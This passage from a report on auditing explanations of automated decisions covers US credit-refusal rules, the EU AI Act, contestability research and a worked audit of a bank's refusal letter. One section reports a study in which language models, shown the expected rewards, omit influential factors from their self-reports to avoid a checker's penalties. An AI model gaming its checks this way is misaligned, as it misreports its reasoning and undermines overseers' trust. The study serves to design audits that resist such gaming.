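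The fine was for missing information, and the board's summary does not mention any test of whether the reasons Uber gave were true. In a case like this, even a faithful reason might not help a driver much. "Your reviews were too low" could exactly describe the rule used to suspend him without telling him whether passengers had marked him down for his driving, his accent or the traffic.

### Refusal letters in the United States

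US law has required reasons for credit refusals since long before lenders used machine learning. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach a passing score is not specific enough.

The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to her ability to repay. These rules require a faithful answer to the model question. The applicant has no right to advice on recourse, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding "too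 short".

A refusal letter that names a factor without saying what was wrong with it can hide a mistake. Some of the tools tested on real credit data ranked features by the size of their effect, regardless of whether they helped or hurt the applicant, so they could list an applicant's good mortgage record as a reason for refusing her. She would know that "your mortgage payments were late" was wrong, but if the letter said only "mortgage payment record", she might assume that the bank had found a problem.

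The commentary on Regulation B lets lenders choose among comparison groups, and the choice can change the reasons they give, so two letters with different reasons may both meet the accuracy requirement. The regulation does not entitle applicants to query the model or see how the lender chose its reasons, so they cannot easily tell whether a difference is permitted or an error.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published guidance that a lender cannot excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by saying that its model is too complex to explain. In further guidance in 2023, the bureau warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from a standard checklist if it did not reflect the real one. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it would remain even if the bureau withdrew this guidance.

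The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, contains a right to an explanation that differs from both the GDPR's and the American one. Article 86 covers certain decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals, even if the decision is not fully automated. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. If a loan officer reads a score and refuses the loan, the explanation has to cover how the score contributed to the officer's choice. Rerunning the model cannot show this, because the model does not include the officer's judgement. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

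### Whether an explanation can overturn a decision

The EU court said the main purpose of an explanation under the GDPR is to let people contest automated decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual explanations are not good enough for this, even when faithful.

One way to judge a decision is by the decision-maker's own standard. Suppose a bank wants to lend to anyone with at least a 90 per cent chance of repaying. If 93 per cent of people with an applicant's true characteristics repay, the bank should approve her. If its model estimates 86 per cent and the bank refuses, the decision is wrong by the bank's own standard, whether or not she would have repaid. To overturn the refusal, she needs evidence that the model made this error in her case.

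Freiesleben and colleagues ask what it proves when an explanation looks suspicious because it conflicts with common sense. They assume that the common-sense rule is correct.

- A counterfactual explanation shows that the bank would have approved an almost identical applicant. If the two should get the same decision, the bank has treated one of them wrongly, but the mistake could be the other person's approval.
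- LIME indicates that a higher income lowers the applicant's estimated chance of repaying, when it should raise it. If LIME fits the model closely enough, some estimate near her must be wrong. The error may be too small to change any decision, including hers.
- An anchor shows that the bank refuses 95 per cent of similar people with high card use, although ample savings ought to be enough for approval. If more than 5 per cent of the similar people have both high card use and ample savings, the exceptions cannot include them all. The bank must be refusing someone wrongly, but the anchor does not identify the person.

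In each case the applicant has shown that the model makes an error somewhere near her own data. Freiesleben and colleagues regard this as weak evidence, because most models make errors somewhere.

The anchor argument seems too pessimistic on one point. If ample savings are sufficient for approval and the applicant has them, then her refusal is wrong, and she does not need the anchor to show it. She would still have difficulty proving that the rule has no exceptions. Freiesleben and colleagues note that large debts can outweigh a high salary, and they could outweigh ample savings too.

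They propose that three kinds of evidence are strong enough to reverse a decision. One is a mistake in the applicant's record, if correcting it would change the result. To show this, she would need to see her data and test corrected values in the model. Another is relevant information that the model did not use. For example, if a program flags a student's work as cheating, she could produce her drafts.

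The third is disagreement among equally good models. A bank could train 100 models by the same procedure, with different random starting points and similar settings, and find that 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.

The models' disagreement shows that the procedure is unreliable for people like her, which is a good reason to review her case. It does not prove an error in her own decision, and Freiesleben and colleagues find the same shortcoming in counterfactuals and LIME. Nor does it mean that her refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. The bank has already used one of the 70 models that produce a refusal, and if refusal is the right answer, all 70 are right.

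### When an explanation is enough for a review

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish the evidence needed to overturn a decision from the evidence needed to trigger a review. For a review, they require only a serious possibility of error, so an applicant would not have to prove her whole case at the start. A counterfactual explanation could meet this standard even if it could never overturn the decision on its own.

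This reply needs limits, because most models have errors near an applicant's case, and if any such error were enough, nearly everyone could demand a review. The reply is much stronger when a counterfactual concerns something the decision-maker should not have used. In Huang and Grote's example, a hiring program rejects Kenji, who would have got the job either with one more year of experience or if he had been white. The counterfactual about race concerns his own rejection, so he does not have to infer an error from someone else's case. It gives him grounds to complain even if the extra year is the smaller change. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside, so their argument does not rule out such a complaint.

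Kenji still has to find out about it, and an employer that gets to choose the explanation will probably tell him about the year of experience. Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Even these questions may miss discrimination, because a program could reject a black woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or a black man. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations to test. Companies also have reasons to limit the number of questions, since the answers could reveal the model or other people's data. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers could help people choose what to ask, which would cost money. They conclude that counterfactual explanations are unlikely to be enough without such support.

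Some errors are easier to find in a person's recorded data than in an explanation of the decision. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded her debts incorrectly. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the error only if it happened to mention the wrong figure, but a copy of her record would show it.

Freiesleben and colleagues say that the GDPR arguably already gives people the evidence they recommend. The case is strongest for the applicant's own data, which the Court of Justice says she can check, and for additional information, since Article 22 gives her the right to express her point of view. The case is weaker for access to the model, because the court accepted that a company could describe the effect of different data but did not say that the applicant could choose the data. That right would have mattered to CK. She might have learned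 most by submitting her own record unchanged, to see whether the program returned the good score the firm had reported or the bad one that led to her being refused a contract.

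## How auditors check an explanation in practice

CK could not submit her own record to the company's program, but an auditor with the right access could, and could then compare the company's stated reasons with what the program does. Most official guidance lists the parts of a system to examine but leaves the choice of tests to auditors. Detailed test procedures come mainly from researchers and are still proposals.

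### What official guidance asks for

The public audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK wrote a joint white paper on auditing machine learning in government. Public auditors had little guidance on the subject, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. The Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* says the white paper draws on pilot audits and on the offices' experience with ordinary software projects. Some of the risks the white paper identifies come from how people run a project. The NAO's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* warns that developers may pursue a numerical measure of performance and neglect transparency and fairness, and that the officials who own a model may not tell developers what they need.

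The *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024), from an expert programme of the European Data Protection Board, separates the training of a model, its operation, and the decisions people make with its output. It says an audit should inspect the system as an organisation has implemented it. This matters for explanations because a cut-off or a loan officer can change the result after the model has run. *Annexe 3*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes several ways to graph a model's behaviour and advises choosing among them case by case.

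Banks face the most detailed rules. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed guidelines on model risk management from authorities in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. All of them require banks to validate models, and the validators must be independent of the developers, but only a couple of the guidelines explicitly mention explainability. Internal auditors generally check only that the bank follows its own risk framework, so a bank can pass an internal audit without anyone testing the explanation in a loan refusal letter. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, similarly covers how an organisation manages its AI, not whether a particular explanation is true.

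The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) clarified its position on machine learning in its revised guide to the models banks use to calculate capital. These models must be adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025). In 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on credit refusals by complex models, as Shanklin and colleagues note, but lenders must still give accurate reasons for refusals.

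Auditors also need to check what a source means by "explainable". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use it for why a model produced an output and "interpretable" for how, while NIST, the US standards institute, uses the two words the other way round. The Banque de France's *Tech Sprint Summary Report* (2024) includes both questions under explainability and links auditing mainly to the "why".

There is less evidence about what auditors do than about what they should do. In one documented case, FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, looked more deeply into what drove a system's results and how it behaved under different conditions where firms had to justify decisions to clients or authorities. Karimi reports a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners, not specifically auditors, that asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct. Some of those who used only simple models answered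 that the model was inherently interpretable. This is reasonable for a short scoring formula, but someone still has to check the letter that a bank derives from it.

### What each kind of access can test

The causal claims an auditor can test depend on what the company lets her see.

| Access | What she can test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and decisions only | Whether they contradict each other, and whether a stated rule holds for other people it covers | Whether changing a factor would change the output |
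| Queries | Whether changing an input changes the output, for real or invented applicants | How the program treats inputs she never tries, and whether it is the program in use |
| Full model | The same, plus how the program codes each input and whether the explanation software gives the reported result | Why the model learned a pattern, and what causes what in applicants' lives |
| Training data and development records | How people entered the data, what the outcome labels mean, and which comparison group the explanation used | The direction of many causal arrows, and causes that nobody recorded |

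When auditors check how a model makes decisions, they usually gain the most from being able to query it instead of only reading its explanations. If each explanation covers few people, an auditor who cannot query the model may need an impractical number of cases to verify the explanations. In Liu and Yang's experiment, a language model that could query the model it was auditing found almost every planted flaw, and access to internal weights added little. Full access helps most when the meaning of an input is unclear, as with the caseworkers' comments in Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model.

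Development records help with the history question but don't answer it. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that observational data cannot show whether explanations treat groups fairly unless someone adds causal assumptions. An auditor who can query the program can change the field for sex and see whether the reasons change, but she needs a causal graph to know what else in the application would be different if the applicant's sex were different. Popoola and Sheppard also propose a six-step audit of explanations.

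Sometimes the bank lacks access too. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a UK survey in which half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied the models. Supervisors disagree about how banks should handle such models. Under US guidance, a bank can rely more on testing the model with changed inputs and comparing it with other models. Under Japan's, a bank can validate the model using the best information available. The United Arab Emirates considers a model unfit for use if the bank does not fully understand it.

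A company can manipulate its explanations, so an auditor should choose her own test cases whenever she can.

### A refusal letter and the claim it makes

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant and gives two reasons in its letter, high card use and low income. The bank's program calculates a risk score and refuses anyone who scores above 50. The applicant scored 54.

| Feature | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those just approved |
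|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Length of credit history | 5 years | 8 years | 11 years |
| Income | $30,000 | $45,000 | $36,000 |

The auditor can query the program but does not know its formula. The formula adds half a point for each percentage point of card use, 6 points for each missed payment and 2 for each inquiry, and subtracts 1 point for each year of credit history. It does not use income.

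The auditor first turns the letter into a claim that a test could prove wrong. "High card use and low income" could mean that the bank would have approved the applicant if both had been better, or that these two factors would have led to a refusal whatever else was in the file. She writes down both versions and defines "better" as the average card use and income of applicants who were only just approved. This keeps the comparison close to the threshold, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend. She makes these choices before running any tests so that neither she nor the bank can pick the version that gives the most convenient result.

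She then checks that the program she is querying is the one the bank used to refuse the applicant. The original application should score 54 again, and the same cut-off should apply. One match could be luck, or the bank could have prepared for it, so she also reruns 300 decisions drawn at random from the bank's log. If all of them match, she can be 95 per cent confident that the program would give a different result for less than about 1 per cent of the decisions in the log.

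### Rerunning the explanation

The bank's software used conditional SHAP values, which credit a feature for the information it carries about other features. Applicants with this woman's income use 74 per cent of their card limits on average, compared with 50 per cent for all applicants, so her income gets some of the credit for her card use. This example assumes, for simplicity, that no other features are related. The auditor repeats the calculation with marginal SHAP values and then with a different comparison group.

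| SHAP version and comparison group | Card use | Income | Inquiries | Credit history | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, all applicants (the bank's) | 14 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Marginal, all applicants | 20 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Marginal, those just approved | 5 | 0 | 2 | 6 | −6 |

Card use is one of the top two reasons in every row. The other is income, inquiries or a short credit history, depending on the settings.

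*Local Additive Feature Attribution* suggests that an auditor investigating such disagreements first confirm that both calculations explain the same output and define the features in the same way. She should then compare how they fill in unknown features and which baseline they use, and measure any sampling error by comparing each result with a longer run. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement between methods. Here, the treatment of unknown features and the choice of baseline account for the whole difference. The paper treats dependence on a baseline as a failure only when someone hides the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one. A refusal letter normally doesn't mention a baseline, so an applicant is likely to read its reasons as the only correct ones.

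### Testing the reasons on the program

The auditor tests whether the cited factors were necessary for the refusal by replacing their values with those of applicants who were only just approved, leaving everything else unchanged.

| What she replaces | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Card use and income | 49 | Approved |
| Card use only | 49 | Approved |
| Income only | 54 | Refused |
| Credit history only | 48 | Approved |
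| Inquiries only | 52 | Refused |
| Missed payments only | 60 | Refused |

To test whether the letter's two reasons were sufficient, the auditor keeps the applicant's card use and income and replaces the other three features. The score is 52, so the applicant is still refused. The letter therefore passes both tests, although one of its reasons is false. The auditor discovers this only because she also tests each factor separately.

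Income might still matter in combination with another feature, so the auditor also changes it in 1,000 other applications chosen at random. If no score changes, she can be 95 per cent confident that this change in income affects the scores of fewer than about 0.3 per cent of applications. She should also repeat the main tests with the values of many real applicants, since an average profile may not describe anyone.

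It means little that the letter passed, because the five features form ten possible pairs, and replacing any one of five of those pairs gets the applicant approved. Replacing the letter's pair lowers her score by 5 points, compared with 2.8 for the average pair and 11 for the best pair, card use and credit history. The auditor can try all ten pairs here, but for a model with hundreds of features she would have to sample, as the researchers did in the perturbation test on real credit data.

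The bank might reply that low income is the real reason, because it forced the applicant to rely on her cards. This is a claim about what caused her card use, so the auditor has to vary the causal graph instead of the application. The score would fall to 50 if card use were 82 per cent. In the bank's records, card use is 1.6 percentage points lower for each extra $1,000 of income. If income causes that whole difference, another $5,000 a year would have been enough. If income causes only half of it, she would have needed $10,000. If income causes none of it, because illness leads to both low income and high card use, no raise would have helped. A fuller sensitivity analysis would vary the strength of the confounding step by step, but these three cases are enough to show that the bank cannot tell her that a particular raise would lead to approval.

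The auditor can report that high card use made a difference to the refusal and that the income field did not. A longer credit history would also have reversed the decision, but the letter left this out. The effect of the applicant's income on her card use remains unknown. The letter breaks the accuracy rule in US Regulation B by naming income, which the program did not score. It is less clear whether the letter also breaks the rule against omitting a principal reason, because the official commentary allows two comparisons that give different results. A short credit history is the largest factor compared with just-approved applicants, but only the third largest compared with all applicants.

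### Checking factors that the explanation leaves out

An auditor who tested only the two reasons in the letter would have missed credit history. If companies know auditors work this way, they have a reason to leave factors out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this incentive mathematically and tests it with language models.

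In one setup, a model answers a question and then rates how much each factor influenced the answer, from 0 to 1. A factor's true influence is the probability that the answer changes when someone replaces that factor. A checker can test only some of the factors, and tries three replacements for each one tested. The model's penalty for a tested factor is the squared difference between its rating and the share of replacements that changed the answer.

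Suppose replacing a factor changes the answer half the time, so an accurate rating is 0.5. Three replacements can only give a share of changed answers of 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so even an accurate rating receives an average penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.083, when the checker tests this factor. A rating of 0 would receive an average penalty of 0.25 + 0.083, or about 0.333. But if the checker chooses factors in proportion to their ratings, it never tests a factor rated 0, so the model avoids the penalty by leaving the factor out. A bonus for each tested factor that the model had reported creates the opposite problem, because the model can raise its score by overrating factors that had no effect.

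If the chance that a factor is tested does not depend on the ratings, a false rating only raises the expected penalty. Zhang and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the checker reserves a small share of the tests for factors chosen regardless of the ratings and uses the rest as before. This requires no extra tests.

One study measured how much certain factors influenced the answers of five commercial language models. Each model answered 200 questions from each of four collections, which covered social bias, arithmetic, reading and common sense. For each of the resulting 4,000 cases, a simulated agent chose the ratings that would minimise its expected penalty.

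| How the checker chooses factors | Factors rated truthfully |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 63.1% (the other 36.9% were rated 0) |
| Independently of the ratings | 100% |
| 10% of tests independently, the rest in proportion | About 98% |

The same pattern appeared with two other penalty formulas. When the researchers showed the real language models the expected reward for each option, the models also switched almost completely between hiding factors and telling the truth. They responded much less strongly when they had only a description of the rule.

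An independent share of 10 per cent will not always be enough. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, if every factor changes the answer half the time, the share must exceed 25 per cent for a model to score better by rating honestly than by rating every factor 0. Making ten replacements for each factor instead of three lowers this threshold to about 9 per cent, because noise then penalises the honest model less.

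No lenders took part in the experiment. A bank's incentive could be stronger than the simulated agent's, since admitting to an illegal reason would harm the bank far more than a noisy test result would. An auditor of refusal letters could apply the experiment's result by reserving some tests for factors chosen at random from the whole application, whether or not the letter mentions them.

### Choosing among measures of faithfulness

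Auditors often want to measure how faithful an explanation is with a single number, but different measures can disagree, as the neighbour and perturbation tests did on real credit data. Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight measures and show that each depends on three choices: which altered inputs to try, which results count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The measures fall into three groups, each based on a different assumption about what an explanation means.

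| Claim | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The attributions predict how the score will change | 2 | Infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)² |
| The score depends on the named features | 3 | Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R) |
| The named features are enough to support the score | 3 | Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R) |

Here s(x) is the score in favour of the output being explained, and R is the set of named features. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness but low infidelity and sufficiency.

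Suppose a program adds 10 points of risk if card use is high, credit history is short, or both. It adds 3 more points for missed payments. An applicant has all three problems, and the auditor compares two explanations that each give one reason. "Removing" a feature means giving it a harmless value.

| Reason given | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
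| High card use | 0 | 3 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 10 |

Card use by itself is enough to trigger 10 of the 13 points, but correcting it alone would change nothing, because the short history would still trigger them. The measure based on correcting one factor at a time therefore ranks missed payments higher, while the measure based on each factor by itself ranks card use higher. Neither ranking is wrong, and better measurement could not reconcile them, because the two measures test different claims.

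Shanklin and colleagues therefore recommend asking what people will use the explanation for, what the rules require it to disclose, and why. A US refusal letter does not have to state how much each factor counted, so infidelity would test a claim that the letter doesn't make. One purpose of the letters is to help applicants find errors and improve their applications, which favours measures of what would happen if a factor changed. Another is to discourage discrimination, which makes a hidden reason especially serious and supports testing factors that the letter omits, although none of the measures in the table above is designed for that. Shanklin and colleagues do not claim that these considerations always lead to a single measure, and they leave open, for example, how to treat two factors that matter only together.

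Combining measures into one number does not avoid the choice. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) propose a "Trust Score", which by default is the average of a stability score and a fidelity score. They tested it on models of malnutrition in Madagascar, using 253 records with 83 features. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the relative change in the prediction when the most important features are removed, so a high score means that removing them changed the prediction little. But they interpret a high score as a sign that the explanation found the right features. LIME scored 0.984 on a neural network when its top three features were removed, meaning the prediction changed by less than 2 per cent, which suggests that LIME had missed the features that mattered. An auditor could catch such a mistake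 by trying the measure on a simple program whose workings she knows, with one correct explanation and one deliberately wrong one.

### What an audit report should record

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes ten items that anyone publishing attributions should report. It illustrates them with SHAP values for a credit-risk model made of decision trees.

| | Item | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|---|
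| 1 | The model, its training data and the output explained | Tree model; probability of default for one applicant |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling | 14 columns of the credit data |
| 3 | The baseline or comparison group | 1,000 samples from the training data |
| 4 | How the method fills in unknown features | Marginal values |
| 5 | The path or sampling method | Exact calculation for trees |
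| 6 | Which mathematical conditions the method meets | Several, including that attributions add up |
| 7 | Sample size, random seeds and approximation error | No sampling error |
| 8 | Whether attributions change when the model is scrambled | Yes; similarity below 0.1 |
| 9 | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10 | Known problems that may apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

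In the earlier refusal, items 3 and 4 would have shown why the bank's software gave income as the reason. Item 9 is less useful as it stands, because a reader needs a comparison, such as the result for random attributions, to tell whether an infidelity of 0.012 is good. The example also omits the stability measure that item 9 requires.

The checklist is a proposal for research papers. An audit report on a real decision should also show that the model being explained is the one that made the decision, quote the reasons the applicant received, and list the tests of factors that those reasons left out.
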